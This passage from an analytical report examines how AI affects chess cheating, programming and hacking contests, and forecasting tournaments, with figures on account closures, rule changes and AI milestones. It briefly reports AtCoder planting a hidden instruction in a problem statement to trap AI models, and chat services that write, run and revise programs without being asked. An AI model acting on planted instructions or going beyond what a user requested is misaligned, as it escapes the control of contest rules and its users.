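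Faster detection also raises the total because Chess.com counts accounts, not people. A cheat who plays 600 games a year and opens a new account after every ban would use up ten accounts a year if the site closed each one after 60 games, and twelve if it closed each one after 50. By mid-2025, the median closed account had played 52 games, 17% fewer than in December 2024, and nearly 40% of closed accounts were no more than two weeks old.

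Because so many closed accounts are new, it may be better to compare closures with sign-ups than with the number of players. Chess.com closed 412,200 accounts in the first quarter of 2026, up 31% from about 314,000 a year earlier. Over the same year, new registrations rose by 23.8% and games by 14.5%, according to *The Board Report* (2026). Closures therefore rose by only about 6% per new account and about 15% per game.

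When Chess.com closes a cheat's account, it refunds the rating points that opponents lost to the cheat. In June 2025 it closed 118,996 accounts and refunded 51.4 million points (*$1,500,000 Tournament Headlines Upcoming Chess Action*, 2025), or about 430 per account. In June 2026 it closed 25% more accounts but refunded only 46.1 million points, or about 310 per account. The ratio was also about 310 in March and May 2026. Unless Chess.com changed its refund rules, the average cheat took fewer points from opponents before being caught, which fits faster detection better than a surge in cheating.

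Closures also include the accounts of people who lose on purpose to play weaker opponents, which doesn't involve engines. Chess.com could also raise or lower the total by changing its evidence threshold, without any change in how people play.

### The Titled Tuesday estimate

Chess.com has made one serious attempt to estimate how many people cheat, including those it doesn't catch. Its Fair Play Team studied Titled Tuesday in *Estimating Cheating Rates in Titled Tuesday* (2024). The team compared the number of surprisingly good results with the number that luck would produce:

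1. A statistical model, trained on earlier Titled Tuesday games, gives each player's chances of a win, draw or loss against each opponent. It relies mainly on ratings.
2. A computer replays every game in an event 10,000 times using those chances.
3. The replays give each player a range that covers at least the middle 95% of their simulated scores. Anyone whose real score is above the range is an "overperformer".
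4. The team subtracts the number of overperformers that an average replay produces and divides the surplus by the number of entrants.

At one event on 18 July 2023, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura scored 10 out of 11. This was within his range of 6.5 to 10.5, so he was not an overperformer. Eight of the 438 entrants were overperformers, three more than the five the team had expected from the replays. That gives an estimated cheating rate of 3/438, or 0.68%. The team stressed that this did not mean that three people cheated, since 17% of the replays had eight or more overperformers by luck alone.

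The team repeated this for 282 events between November 2020 and March 2024. The estimate was above zero in just under two-thirds of them and below 2% in 99%. Chess.com's conclusion that a large majority of events had at least one cheat is too strong, because luck would put the estimate above zero in nearly half of events even if nobody cheated. The share above zero is probably too large to be explained by luck alone, but errors in the model could explain the excess as well as cheating could, for instance if the model underrated young players who were improving quickly.

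Of the 4,340 people who played in the year to March 2024, 674 overperformed at least once. Chess.com eventually closed the accounts of 3.6% of them for cheating in the event, compared with 0.7% of the 3,666 who never overperformed. The site highlighted that overperformers were five times as likely to have their accounts closed.

The groups are about equal in absolute numbers, since 3.6% of 674 is about 24 people and 0.7% of 3,666 is about 26. Half of the cheats whom Chess.com caught had never scored above their range, so the surplus method would have missed them. Cheats who escaped detection were probably even less conspicuous, because unusually high scores attract attention. This suggests that the true rate was higher than the estimate.

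Because a player might cheat in only a few games, the team pooled ten or twenty consecutive events so that small advantages could add up. The estimates then tended to rise, though most stayed below 2%. Pooling does not help detect people who cheat steadily, because their Chess.com ratings rise to match their results, so the model predicts those results. The team's main model partly corrects for this by also using ratings from in-person games.

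Chess.com was also reassured that it had closed the accounts of 1.1% of the year's players, close to its estimates. But the estimates are for single events, and the closures are for a whole year. Suppose there are 100 events a year with 430 entrants each, and 1% of the entrants cheat every time. If the same people cheat at every event, about four people cheat in the year. If different people do, 430 cheat, which is a tenth of everyone who played. An estimate of 1% per event is compatible with either, so the similar closure rate is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

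### Checks from outside and a change of rules

Regan, whose method of comparing moves with an engine's is standard, independently tested the same event in April 2024. In *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions*, he scored the moves of the lower-rated player in each game on a scale where 50 is normal for the player's rating and the standard deviation is 5. Widespread cheating should raise the average above 50, but none of his averages was above 50.

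This is good evidence against rampant cheating, but it could miss a cheating rate of 1%. If 1% of the performances came from people playing three standard deviations above their level, the average would rise by only 0.15 points. Regan's statistical margins were smaller, at a few hundredths of a point, but his averages started below 50, possibly because the scale underrates people who lose. He also had to adjust for the event's fast time limit. With both complications, his averages could easily be off by 0.15 points in either direction.

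A better test came in September 2025, when Chess.com made its camera software, Proctor, compulsory in prize events. Closer supervision should catch a larger share of cheats, so closures from these events should have risen if people had kept cheating at the same rate, but they fell. *Fair Play Update* (2025) for November reports that all but a couple of that month's 16 closures of titled players' accounts came from ordinary games. The most likely explanation is that the cameras put people off, though some may have found ways to cheat that cameras miss. The total number of titled players caught each month was much the same before and after, and Chess.com did not report prize events and ordinary games separately for the earlier months.

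### What players admit

A survey avoids the problem of detection if people answer honestly. Schu and Haller surveyed 1,924 German club players in spring 2024. Each player thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell in the first ten days of a month, they answered a harmless question, such as whether it was between January and June. Otherwise they said whether they had cheated in the past 12 months. Nobody else could tell which question a "yes" answered.

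The harmless question goes to 32.9% of people, and 49.6% of those should say yes, or 16.3% of the whole sample. If 20.5% of the sample says yes, the remaining 4.2 points must come from the 67.1% who were asked about cheating. Dividing 4.2 by 67.1 gives about 6.2%, Schu and Haller's estimate for online cheating, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1% to 9.3%.

The estimate is fragile because it rests on a small remainder. If 52% of the relevant birthdays fell in the first half of the year instead of 49.6%, the estimate would drop to 5.0%. A few careless answers would also change it. The survey was open to volunteers. It put cheating at 7.1% in person, higher than online, even though arbiters are present at in-person games. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

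Even the bottom of the interval, 3.1%, is well above the 1.1% of Titled Tuesday players whose accounts Chess.com closed in a year. The populations differ, and the survey counts one glance at an engine in a casual game as cheating. Still, a gap in this direction would be expected if detection catches heavy users and misses occasional ones. Multiplying Chess.com's monthly 0.5% by twelve also gives 6%, but the agreement is a coincidence because many closed accounts belong to people who have been banned before.

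### Access without much use

These figures can't show how engine use began, because the table starts in 2020, long after anyone with a phone could get better moves than a world champion's. A natural experiment on the arrival of engines would need records from the 1990s and 2000s, when few people played online and sites monitored play much less closely. Monthly account closures rose nearly tenfold between May 2020 and early 2026, but play also grew greatly. Chess.com closed about 120 accounts per million games it reviewed in May 2020 and about 160 per million games played in early 2026.

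The figures are more useful for separating access from use. Nearly every online player has access to an engine, but a much smaller share of games seems to involve someone who uses one. Chess.com closed 412,200 accounts in the first quarter of 2026. At the median of 52 games each, they played about 21 million games. Judging by the count for 17 February in *State of Chess* (2026), people play about 23 million games a day against each other on the site, or about 2.1 billion a quarter. So roughly one game in a hundred involved an account that the site later closed. The share of dishonest games could be higher, since some cheats are never caught and some closed accounts had played far more than the median. It could also be lower, since cheats don't use an engine in every game.

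If most players used engines, the engines would easily decide the results. When cheating occurs in something like one game in a hundred, an honest player's rating still mostly reflects their skill. Keeping cheating that rare depends on detection as well as honesty.

Online chess also kept growing, though unevenly. Chess.com averaged 9.7 million daily users in early 2026, but it had already reached 10 million on its best day in January 2023. *Chess Boom Hits New Heights With 1 Billion Games Played In February* (2023) attributes that surge to a popular picture of the footballers Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo at a chessboard, a chess bot in the form of a kitten, and the cheating controversy around the American grandmaster Hans Niemann, which had prompted Carlsen's warning.

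Chess's growth shows that people don't necessarily abandon a contest once their phones can beat them all, though nobody can say how popular chess would be without engines, because engines play every comparable game too. Chess has advantages that many contests lack. Sites match players of similar strength, so a beginner can enjoy an even game however strong engines are, and most games carry no prize. Where money is at stake, Chess.com relies on supervision. In May 2026, eight months after it made cameras compulsory in Titled Tuesday, it nearly tripled the event's prize fund, to $10,000.

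## Which rules have organisers tried?

Chess sites can enforce a ban on engines by comparing a player's moves with an engine's and requiring cameras at prize events. Organisers of programming and hacking contests have weaker tools. Since 2024, some have banned AI anyway, some have set up separate divisions for people who don't use it, and others have allowed it and changed what they score. AtCoder has rewritten its rules at least six times, usually because AI had become good at something the old rule allowed.

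### Bans that rely on honesty

The Codeforces rule of September 2024 covers everyone in a rated round, including people who compete unofficially. The site's founder, who posts as MikeMirzayanov, wrote that contestants may use AI to translate a problem statement and to complete small pieces of code. They may not give a model any part of a problem to solve, or ask it why the judge rejected their program.

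Commenters quickly found unclear cases. One asked how getting the code for Dijkstra's algorithm (a standard way to find the shortest route) from a model differs from pasting it from a file prepared at home, as many regulars do. Others argued over whether a contestant could have AI convert a finished Python program to C++, which runs faster. Some thought the contest should test only problem solving, while others replied that honest contestants lose time converting programs by hand.

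Codeforces relied on its old test for copying to enforce the rule. The test treats two matching programs as evidence of cheating if the code was not public before the round. When a commenter objected that a model can write a different program each time, Mirzayanov replied that the site also cannot tell whether a contestant is secretly working with a large team. He wrote that "we cannot enforce all the rules strictly" in online contests. Another commenter called this a prisoners' dilemma, because cheaters mostly escape punishment and people who obey the rule lose places to them.

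Codeforces already had a partial safeguard in its lower divisions. According to round announcements by RobinFromTheHood, Pa_sha and cry (2024), the official Div. 3 and Div. 4 standings list only "trusted" participants, who have solved at least one problem in each of five or more rated rounds and have never been rated too highly for the division. This keeps throwaway accounts out of the official table, but untrusted entrants still receive ratings, so a cheat with a new account can take rating points from honest participants.

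AtCoder runs algorithm contests at Beginner, Regular and Grand levels. Its first rule on AI, in June 2024, applied only to Beginner contests, where models could solve about half of the problems. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI* (2024) explains that contestants could not paste the problem statement into a model, but could enter anything they had typed themselves after reading it. AtCoder accepted this loophole because it wanted contestants to be able to tell easily whether they were breaking the rule. For Regular and Grand contests, it promised to choose problems that AI could not solve alone.

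AtCoder kept that promise only until November 2024, when it extended a stricter rule to Regular contests. It gave users' dissatisfaction as the reason and said that AI had not yet had much effect on ratings overall (AtCoder, *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC Due to Technological Advancement*, 2024). It later exempted the top division of these contests until models could solve many of its easier problems (AtCoder, *Generative AI Rule Changes Regarding ARC Div. 1*).

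The Grand contests were the last to change. On 28 September 2025, AI solved problem C of AtCoder Grand Contest 073 (*We will hold AtCoder Grand Contest 073*). In *About the AI Usage in AGC073*, the contest's administrator, maroonrk, apologised and said that GPT-5 Pro had failed to solve the problem when tested up to the query limit. As far as maroonrk knew, only models on paid plans could solve it, which made matters worse. The contest stayed rated because the rules had allowed AI, and cancelling the ratings would have amounted to changing the rules retroactively. AtCoder banned AI from later Grand contests.

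The rules that followed in October 2025 cover all three levels. Contestants may use a chatbot only to translate the problem statement, and must begin with a prompt AtCoder wrote. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC Due to Technological Advancement* (2025) also bans AI code completion, because a tool may suggest much more than the contestant wanted and AtCoder could not set a workable limit. However, contestants may use code that AI wrote for them before the contest (AtCoder, 2025, full rules).

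These dates give only a rough record of how AI moved up through the levels, from Beginner contests in June 2024 to Grand contests in autumn 2025, because AtCoder also acted on complaints. It admitted in 2024 that it often cannot detect violations. In 2026 it apparently tried to bait AI models. *Atcoder's way to prevent generative AI* (xhsy20231024, 2026) reports a hidden instruction in a problem statement.

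LakeCTF, a Swiss hacking contest, has one of the simplest bans. Players may use machine translation but no other generative AI, not even code completion. The organisers considered allowing only free models, or allowing chatbots but not agents. They say they wanted a rule that nobody could argue about, and they expected free models to improve until a free-only limit became useless. They don't plan to enforce the ban and chose to trust players instead, because a determined player could run a model on their own computer, just as players could always share flags.

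### What happens when organisers enforce a ban

RITSEC's organisers, by contrast, policed their ban strictly at their 2026 contest. They allowed questions about general concepts, such as how a common type of attack works, but disqualified teams that gave a model the puzzle's files. The organiser who writes on sylvie.fyi checked the top 15 to 20 teams for signs of AI use every few hours, then extended the check to about the top 50 after the event.

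The appeals showed that some of the disqualified teams had not read the rules. In others, most members had obeyed the ban while a few broke it and lied to their teammates. BYUCTF also banned AI, and its organisers had to ban 65 teams, some for cheating that didn't involve AI, before they had ten clean teams at the top of the scoreboard. Most of these bans were for one member's actions, according to camel4.dev. Larger teams are more likely to include someone who cheats. If one player in twenty breaks the rules, a team of ten has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them.

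The RITSEC organiser also concluded that staff at Anthropic had run one of the banned teams and that a group from the Chinese AI company Z.ai had run another. The Z.ai group identified itself when it asked to return. Someone at Anthropic acknowledged the complaint and said the company was adding safeguards. The organiser objects to companies taking places on a scoreboard reserved for people, but not to their testing models on the puzzles.

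The organiser considers the experiment largely successful but doubts that a strict ban suits most events or that the same enforcement methods will work for long. Those methods took many hours of staff time and covered only the top of the ranking. The final top ten should therefore be a fairly good guide to human skill, but a team in 200th place may have relied on a model without anyone checking.

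### Separate divisions in hacking contests

Two hacking contests in 2026 offered an alternative to a ban. KalmarCTF let teams declare that they made little use of language models and gave those teams a separate scoreboard. It offered no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie. The RITSEC organiser reported that players mostly praised this idea, and several comments on CTFtime singled it out.

UMassCTF (2026) ran an "Old Fashioned" division alongside its regular one, with the same puzzles. The organisers encouraged Old Fashioned players to use chatbots to learn, write scripts and find bugs, but did not allow them to hand a puzzle to an agent and wait for the flag. The organisers relied on an honour system and reserved all prizes for the regular division, since money would give people a reason to cheat. An Old Fashioned team that wanted points towards CTFtime's world ranking could submit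 its flags in both divisions.

Giving up prizes makes a ban easier for these contests to maintain, but it also makes their results less useful to outsiders. An employer can't treat an unofficial scoreboard as proof of skill when the ban depends on players choosing to follow it. UMassCTF allows chatbots, so its ranking also reflects some AI help.

### AtCoder's heuristic contests

AtCoder was much more permissive in its heuristic contests, where entrants spend hours or days improving a solution to one problem. Its June 2025 rules let entrants ask a chatbot for ideas or have it write their code, but barred them from using a script to make a model write many programs and then select the best (AtCoder, 2025). AtCoder's example was sending the same prompt 100 times and comparing the results.

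AtCoder feared that such methods would make the contests "pay-to-win", especially the short ones, which leave people little time for trial and error. The rule was mainly preventive, since AtCoder thought most past AI use had not involved such methods (*Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC*, 2025). Six months later, Sakana AI's agent won AHC058, which showed how strong such methods were.

The rule depended on a clear difference between a chatbot and an automated system, and that difference disappeared. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (July 2026) reported that some ordinary chat services, given a standard prompt, would write a program, run it on test cases and improve it repeatedly without being asked. A contestant could therefore break the rule by accident and had no reliable way to find out what the service had done.

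AtCoder banned conversational AI from short heuristic contests starting on 29 August 2026. According to its *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026), it did so because contestants' own reasoning and experiments counted for less and less, and because expensive subscriptions bought better models, longer reasoning and more attempts. The table compares the old and new rules with those for algorithm contests.

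| During the contest, may a contestant… | Short heuristic, June 2025 to August 2026 | Short heuristic, since 29 August 2026 | Algorithm, since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| have AI translate the problem statement? | Yes | With a set prompt | With a set prompt |
| use AI code completion? | Yes | Three approved products | No |
| ask a chatbot for ideas or code? | Yes | No | No |
| have AI write many programs automatically and pick the best? | No | No | No |

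AtCoder allows code completion in short heuristic contests because the programs are longer and would be tedious to write under a full ban. It also argues that completion tools answer at once and do not reason for long about a problem. That was true of the approved products in August, but it could change, just as chat services began running their own test cases.

AtCoder plans to split its long heuristic contests into a Human Only division and a With AI division. Its *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026) described the design and asked contestants which format they wanted. Both divisions would get the same problem and appear in one table that marks each entrant's division, but their ratings would be separate. AtCoder wants to avoid a complete ban on AI in these contests because they need a lot of code, and people who program with AI every day might stay away.

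Entrants in the With AI division could use publicly available services. AtCoder would still forbid specialised agents like Sakana AI's and any home-made automated system, because it wants a contest between people, not between AI developers. At the time of the survey, it had not decided whether to allow chat services that improve programs on their own. Allowing them may make the ranking largely reflect which subscription people can afford, but banning them will again require contestants to know what happens inside the service.

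KalmarCTF and UMassCTF removed the reward for cheating, but AtCoder intends to award ratings in both of its divisions. A contestant who secretly uses AI would gain more by entering the Human Only division, where honest contestants are weaker.

AtCoder does not want to keep tightening its rules as models improve, partly because it expects few people to keep writing large amounts of code without AI. Once AI is cheap enough, it may offer an official AI service with a fixed credit limit and forbid all others. Everyone would then have the same help, and the ranking would measure how well people use it. Online entrants could still secretly use a private model, so AtCoder would face the same enforcement problem. The rule could work much better in a supervised final, where the organisers control the computers.

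The August change could show how much AI had been affecting results. The ban applied only to short contests, so long ones can serve as a comparison group until AtCoder divides them. If AI had been helping weaker contestants overtake stronger ones, people's results from before 2023 should predict their places in short contests better after the ban than just before it, with no such improvement in long contests. AtCoder's standings are public, but nobody appears to have published this comparison or compared how many people entered before and after. Any estimate would be imprecise for now, since AtCoder held only about one heuristic contest every three weeks in the first eight months of 2026.

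In July, AtCoder planned to hold fewer short contests and more long ones, but it withdrew that plan and will set the balance according to how many people take part in each type.

### Chess with engines allowed

Chess has the longest experience of open computer help. In 1998, Garry Kasparov, who had lost to Deep Blue the year before, played a match against the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. Kasparov called this "advanced chess" and hoped it would produce better games, without blunders. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers a month earlier. Six games are too few to prove much, but the result is consistent with computers having reduced Kasparov's advantage.

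Freestyle chess also allowed teams and any kind of consultation. Two American amateurs with three computers won a large online tournament in 2005, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. At that time people could still improve on a computer's play. The German correspondence player Arno Nickel, who was used to working with engines, won two games and drew one against Hydra, then the most powerful chess computer.

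Correspondence chess is the best place to check whether they still do. Players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) permits engines. The final of its 34th world championship began in December 2024. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) lists 54% of the games as finished, all of them draws. Some of the unfinished games may still produce a winner, because players tend to agree draws early in quiet positions and play on in difficult ones.

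Correspondence players used to win often. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, an essay by a correspondence player, reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. As late as 1996, its author won a North American event with nine more wins than losses. The engines then on sale were too weak to make much difference.

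When most games are drawn, a tournament has few results by which to rank its players. Suppose 17 players each meet once, for a total of 136 games. If 97% are drawn, only about four games have a winner, and a single careless mistake may affect the standings more than a year of good analysis.

The draws don't quite prove that people add nothing to an engine. If chess is a draw when both sides play well, even a player who improves on the engine's advice can't beat an opponent whose engine is good enough. A better test would be to enter an unguided engine and see whether it finishes below the human players. But if it also drew every game, the contest could no longer show whether people add anything, and for practical purposes the engine would do as well without them.

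The ICCF has looked for ways to make games decisive again. ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) describes tests of a scoring system that distinguishes between kinds of draw and can give more credit to a player who ends with an advantage. A reader objected that a player who is a pawn down in a drawn position would have a reason to drag the game out. In *ICCF tries to value draws*, a forum user replying to Uski described a tournament for strong players in which games start from deliberately unbalanced positions. According to ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*, the rules committee also discussed a separate division without engines, but the idea did not win a majority.

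However, Tani reports that entries for the championship's stages are stable overall, and that preliminary entries rose by almost 23% in a year.

### Contests built around AI

Metaculus avoids the problem of hidden bots by giving declared bots their own prizes. It offers $50,000 in each of three tournaments a year, and $1,000 in each of a series of two-week contests for people who want quick feedback (Metaculus, 2026). Donations from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI help pay for entrants' use of language models, which reduces the advantage of a large budget. Bot makers must answer a survey about their methods to receive a prize, so the tournaments also produce data on what works.

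Bots can't win prizes in the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular tournament for people, but someone could still copy a bot's forecasts and enter as a human. Cheating is less of a risk in the bot rankings, because passing off a person's forecasts as a bot's would be slow and would gain little now that bots and people are about equally accurate. The bot rankings reflect both skill in building the bot and the quality of the underlying model.

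An exhibition match also keeps AI out of the human ranking. OpenAI's system won both of AtCoder's 2026 matches, so nobody earned the Humanity Prevails Award, but the ordinary prizes still went to people. Exhibitions are easy to police because everybody knows which entrant is the only AI. They also give AI companies a legitimate way to do what the two teams did at RITSEC.

Other organisers have made AI a subject of their contests. In March 2026, the University of California, Santa Barbara, added "agentic" puzzles, about security tasks involving AI agents, to its long-running student contest, iCTF. UCSB (2026) reports that these made up 16 of the 39 puzzles for high schools. Anthropic funded that division's $6,000 in prizes. UCSB does not give results by type of puzzle, so it is unclear whether the new ones ranked teams differently. Players seem to want more AI puzzles, which made up 70% of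 the requests for the next Ph0wn contest, according to cryptax.

Entrants in a contest run by the security organisation OWASP find and repair flaws in six deliberately insecure applications. The contest's rules, *The Fine Print*, encourage AI for both tasks but forbid floods of automated submissions. NorthSec, a Canadian event, tried asking players to report AI use when they submitted a flag. As cryptax points out, players can lie, and it is hard to classify a puzzle on which AI "helped a bit".

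When organisers allow unlimited use of AI, money can affect the ranking. It may have done so at BSidesSF, where speed broke the ties. According to Include Security, the winners used a small, fast model for the easiest puzzles and a slower one that reasons more deeply for the hardest. However, cryptax doubts that many players pay to win. Fewer than 30% of those who answered Ph0wn's feedback form had a paid account, though nearly all teams seemed to have one at Insomni'hack, a more competitive event. Most reused a subscription from work or a friend. Deliberate spending is therefore less of a problem, but an entrant whose employer pays for the best models still has an advantage.

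### Paying for new kinds of puzzle

In mid-2026 the security firm OtterSec set up the Save CTFs Fund, which offers $100,000 for contests whose rankings remain meaningful when entrants use AI. Debono, who announced the fund, opposes banning AI and thinks new models will outpace attempts to make puzzles harder. He argues that organisers should instead score solutions by how well they perform against other teams' solutions.

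Debono tested the idea in June with a puzzle built around a shooting game. Teams had to work out how the game communicated with its server, then write cheats and bots to beat other teams' players. He reports that the ranking reflected effort well and that the teams took different approaches. One noticed a weakness in another team's bot and exploited it from above. But he concedes that it is unclear how to apply the format to web security or cryptography, and that anticipating opponents' tactics began to matter more than he would like.

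Existing competitive formats have their own problems. In an attack-defence contest, a team needs several people and a lot of software prepared in advance, and AI can make that software even more important. In King of the Hill, organisers repeatedly run teams' programs against each other and award points each round. If the points are added up, a team that slowly builds an excellent program may never catch one that entered a poor program early. Debono suggests counting only a team's best rounds or giving later rounds more weight.

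Relative scoring prevents ties, but it doesn't guarantee that human skill will affect the result. AtCoder's heuristic contests have always scored solutions on a scale with no known maximum, and an AI beat every finalist there in July. Debono acknowledges that models are good at improving a score step by step, so he considers puzzles that ask for the shortest possible program nearly hopeless too. He hopes that a game with enough variables will reward a person for noticing something that opponents and their models miss. The evidence for this so far comes from one puzzle, described by its author.

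### Supervision, live play and explanations

A ban on language models is credible when organisers can supervise the players. At LakeCTF's in-person final, about 80 players competed for eight hours without language models. EPFL lists scores from 1,843 for the winner, a Vietnamese team, down to 657, with only 14 points between first and second. Scoreboards elsewhere were tied, but the ban may not be the only cause of this spread, since the final had few teams and hard puzzles. Some tasks would have been difficult to give to a model anyway, such as using a string to pull a plastic duck from a paddling pool.

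A hacking final in Singapore in April 2026 had similar aims. According to *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (2026), 50 people had six hours to solve five puzzles that the organisers had tried to make hard for the leading models. But the finalists had qualified online a month earlier, and an online qualifier can let in people who relied on AI and leave out people who did not.

Supervision costs money and reduces the number of people who can take part. Organisers could supply computers without internet access, but cryptax notes that this is expensive, that players like their own equipment, and that they can get around a blocked network with a phone connection. Puzzles on a device with no outside connection worked well at Ph0wn, but they limit the topics an author can cover. Regional contests had tried full bans before LakeCTF, and people can travel to a local event cheaply.

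Live play lets organisers watch a few people closely without bringing everyone to one place. In LiveCTF, players share their screens and race to solve the same puzzle. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) describes a qualifier that combined LiveCTF with King of the Hill and ordinary puzzles. The joint Brazilian team that wrote the account had about 73 participants, so even a contest that kept AI out would partly have ranked teams by size.

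Organisers can also ask players to explain their solutions before giving them credit. cryptax lists short talks as one way to do this. A model could prepare the slides, but the players would at least have to learn the material. The result would then certify that players understand their solutions, which matters more to a teacher or an employer than who found the answer first. Talks take time, so they suit small events better than contests with thousands of entrants.

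### What contestants want

Contestants disagree about how much AI use to allow. Pan and colleagues found divided views on whether rules with different tiers of AI use would be fair. Earlier proposals to allow limited use had met wide resistance, because people have unequal access to models and the models differ in quality. A complete ban also has critics. Some players told cryptax that hackers have always been free to use any tool and that AI is one more, while others no longer want to enter contests that permit it.

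Divisions would let both groups compete, but according to cryptax, players often claim in public to hate AI or to use it only for side questions, yet at events it is on nearly every screen. Cryptax attributes this less to lying than to players convincing themselves that they did the hard part. If that is right, some entrants would sincerely choose a human-only division and then break its rules.

Some hacking contests planned to drop their rankings in 2026. This would remove the reason to cheat, but it would also take away the chance to earn a good result, which some players want for their CVs.

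## How far can contest results help to forecast AI?

Contest results are good evidence of when AI reached a given level, but weaker evidence of when ordinary people began to use it. They also show clearly whether a prediction was right, and most contest predictions that gave a date were too cautious. They are a poor guide to when AI will be able to do a whole job, because contest tasks are short and self-contained and a computer checks the answers.

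### Five kinds of contest on one timeline

| Kind of contest | AI beats the best people | AI costs ordinary entrants places | Organisers change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm contests | September 2025 (university teams), July 2026 (AtCoder's finalists) | Between autumn 2024 and September 2025 | June 2024 (AtCoder's Beginner level), September 2024 (Codeforces), October 2025 (all AtCoder levels) |
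| Heuristic contests | December 2025 (an open contest), July 2026 (AtCoder's finalists) | By summer 2026 | June 2025, August 2026 |
| Jeopardy-style hacking contests | Not yet against elite teams | Between spring 2025 and spring 2026 | 2026 (strict bans, separate divisions) |
| Forecasting tournaments | Not yet, but about level since spring 2026 | By October 2025, when models had overtaken the general public | 2024 (bots compete under their own names) |
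| Chess | 1997 | Not visibly online, judging by account closures | Long-standing engine bans, compulsory cameras at Chess.com prize events from September 2025 |

The dates for ordinary entrants are the least certain, because they mostly mark when public models became good enough, and people may have started using them later. Include Security offers a rare direct comparison from one of its staff, who came fifth playing alone at BSidesSF in 2025 and estimates that the same performance without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026. This is one player's guess, but it compares the same person at the same contest a year apart, and the firm says the challenges had not become much easier.

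The order of events varied across the five kinds of contest. In algorithm contests, organisers acted first, then ordinary entrants felt the effect, and the champions lost last. In chess, a purpose-built machine beat the world champion nine years before an engine on an ordinary computer could do the same. Hacking contests changed for ordinary entrants before many organisers had a rule on AI. The agent that entered Codegate's elite final in July 2026 came 18th of 21. Metaculus separated bots from people from the start, when the professional forecasters were well ahead.

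Part of the difference comes from who has access to the strongest system. IBM did not sell copies of Deep Blue to chess players, whereas OpenAI was about to release a model comparable to its AtCoder winner in the week of the finals. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the best models anyone can download are six to seven months behind the leading commercial models in cybersecurity. Banning paid services from a hacking contest would therefore delay contestants' access to comparable AI by about half a year.

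Chess may be less of an exception than it seems from the dates. Programs on sale before 1997 could already beat many amateurs, but few people played online then, so there is hardly any record of amateurs using them to cheat.

Rule changes also reflect how cautious organisers are. AtCoder wrote its first rule when models could solve about half of its Beginner problems, and OpenAI's system beat its finalists 25 months later. RITSEC's organisers enforced a ban on hacking agents only after such agents had become common. A new rule is a useful early sign that models have reached the lower ranks, but forecasters can't use it to predict when a model will beat the champion.

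### Why the middle of the ranking changes first

In algorithm contests, Elo ratings explain why AI tools help lower-rated contestants first. If a public tool performs at rating R, someone rated below R who submits its answers will perform at about R. Someone rated above R gains little, because the tool mostly solves problems that person would have solved anyway.

A contestant rated 1200 has an expected score of 0.15 against an opponent rated 1500. If the contestant submits answers from o3-mini, which Zheng and colleagues rated at 1777, the expected score rises to 0.83. A contestant rated 2600 already has an expected score above 0.99 against the same opponent.

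Each increase in R therefore affects a new group of contestants. Pan and colleagues list ten Codeforces tiers, from Newbie (below 1200) to Legendary Grandmaster (3000 and above). In September 2024, o1-preview's simulated rating of 1258 put it in the second tier. By January 2025, o3-mini had reached the fourth, and by April o4-mini had reached the sixth with a rating of 2116. The share of contestants ahead of the best of these models fell from 38% to 1.5% in seven months.

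Beating the last 1.5% took longer because the top ratings are widely spread. One contestant Pan and colleagues interviewed was rated 3333, which is 1,217 points above o4-mini. The models had gained 858 points between September 2024 and April 2025, or about 123 a month. At that pace, they would have reached 3333 around February 2026.

This extrapolation was roughly right, although the ratings come from two different tests. Minaiev, of OpenAI, said the company's models of early 2026 could not have solved most of the problems its system solved at AtCoder's algorithm final in July. The crossing therefore probably happened between January and July. AtCoder holds the final only once a year, so its results could not date the crossing more precisely.

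A model's Elo rating is a limited guide to which contestants will use it. The rating averages over strengths and weaknesses, and the models of early 2025 were much better at textbook problems than at problems that depend on a new observation. A contestant rated well above such a model could still save time by giving it the textbook problems. The tool also has to be cheap, and contestants have to be willing to use it. Strong chess engines are free, but most online players apparently don't use them.

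### The record of past predictions

People can score a prediction only after agreeing on what counts as success. A question that asked when AI would win a gold medal at the IOI, without specifying the conditions, could have resolved on any of three results. OpenAI's systems passed the gold threshold first with extra submissions, then under the normal submission limit but after the contest, and finally during the contest in August 2025.

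Around that time, people were still arguing about how good the models were. Pan and colleagues contrast OpenAI's IOI result with GPT-5's result on LiveCodeBench Pro, where it solved 5.9% of the hardest problems. They quote Saining Xie, who led that benchmark: "The AlphaGo moment for AI programming has not yet arrived." AlphaGo was the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

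Xie was right at the time, since no AI had yet beaten the best human programmers and Dębiak had just won AtCoder's heuristic final. Understanding AI quotes Dębiak's verdict, "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)". He lost the title to OpenAI's system a year later. Neither remark gave a date or a probability, so nobody can score them as forecasts.

The 5.9% figure would have misled a forecaster more than the remark did. Within weeks, GPT-5 produced 11 of the 12 solutions in OpenAI's winning run at the ICPC World Finals. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark gave models one attempt and no way to run their code, while OpenAI's system at the ICPC could run its programs and resubmit. The benchmark's hardest problems may also have been harder than the ICPC's. Either way, a model that scored low on a strict test could still be close to winning a contest.

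Some other predictions were specific enough to check:

| Date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | AtCoder would choose Regular and Grand problems that AI could not solve alone | AtCoder banned AI in Regular contests after five months, and AI solved a Grand problem in September 2025 |
| October 2025 | The Forecasting Research Institute's trend line put models level with superforecasters in about November 2026 | The institute judged in July 2026 that they probably were |
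| December 2025 | Nochide expected language models to struggle with his problem for AHC058 | Sakana AI's agent won |
| July 2026 | Metaculus's forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup | A bot was in first place on 20 August |

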